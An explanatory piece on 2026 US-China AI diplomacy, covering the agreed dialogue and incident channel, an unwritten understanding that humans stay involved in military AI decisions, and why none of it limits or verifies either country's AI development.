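Xi Jinping visited the White House in September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he called for safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. Each government then published a short text, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither text limits what either country may build.

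The two governments used different names for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout the passage on the new dialogue.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean anything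 from approving each strike to approving a system once, before anyone uses it.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting. The broader 2026 understanding covers all military decisions that use AI, but it has no agreed text. Each government can therefore decide later what it agreed to, and neither can show that the other has broken the agreement.

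Little evidence suggests that stricter terms are close. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi can call for cooperation more easily while the US is refusing, since nobody has yet asked China to accept inspectors or limits on its own developers.

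The incident channel is the most useful of these steps, because it lets each government explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. It may also build some of the trust that a joint slowdown would need. But it only carries what a government chooses to report, so it can't reveal a secret training run or show that a rival is keeping to an agreed pace.
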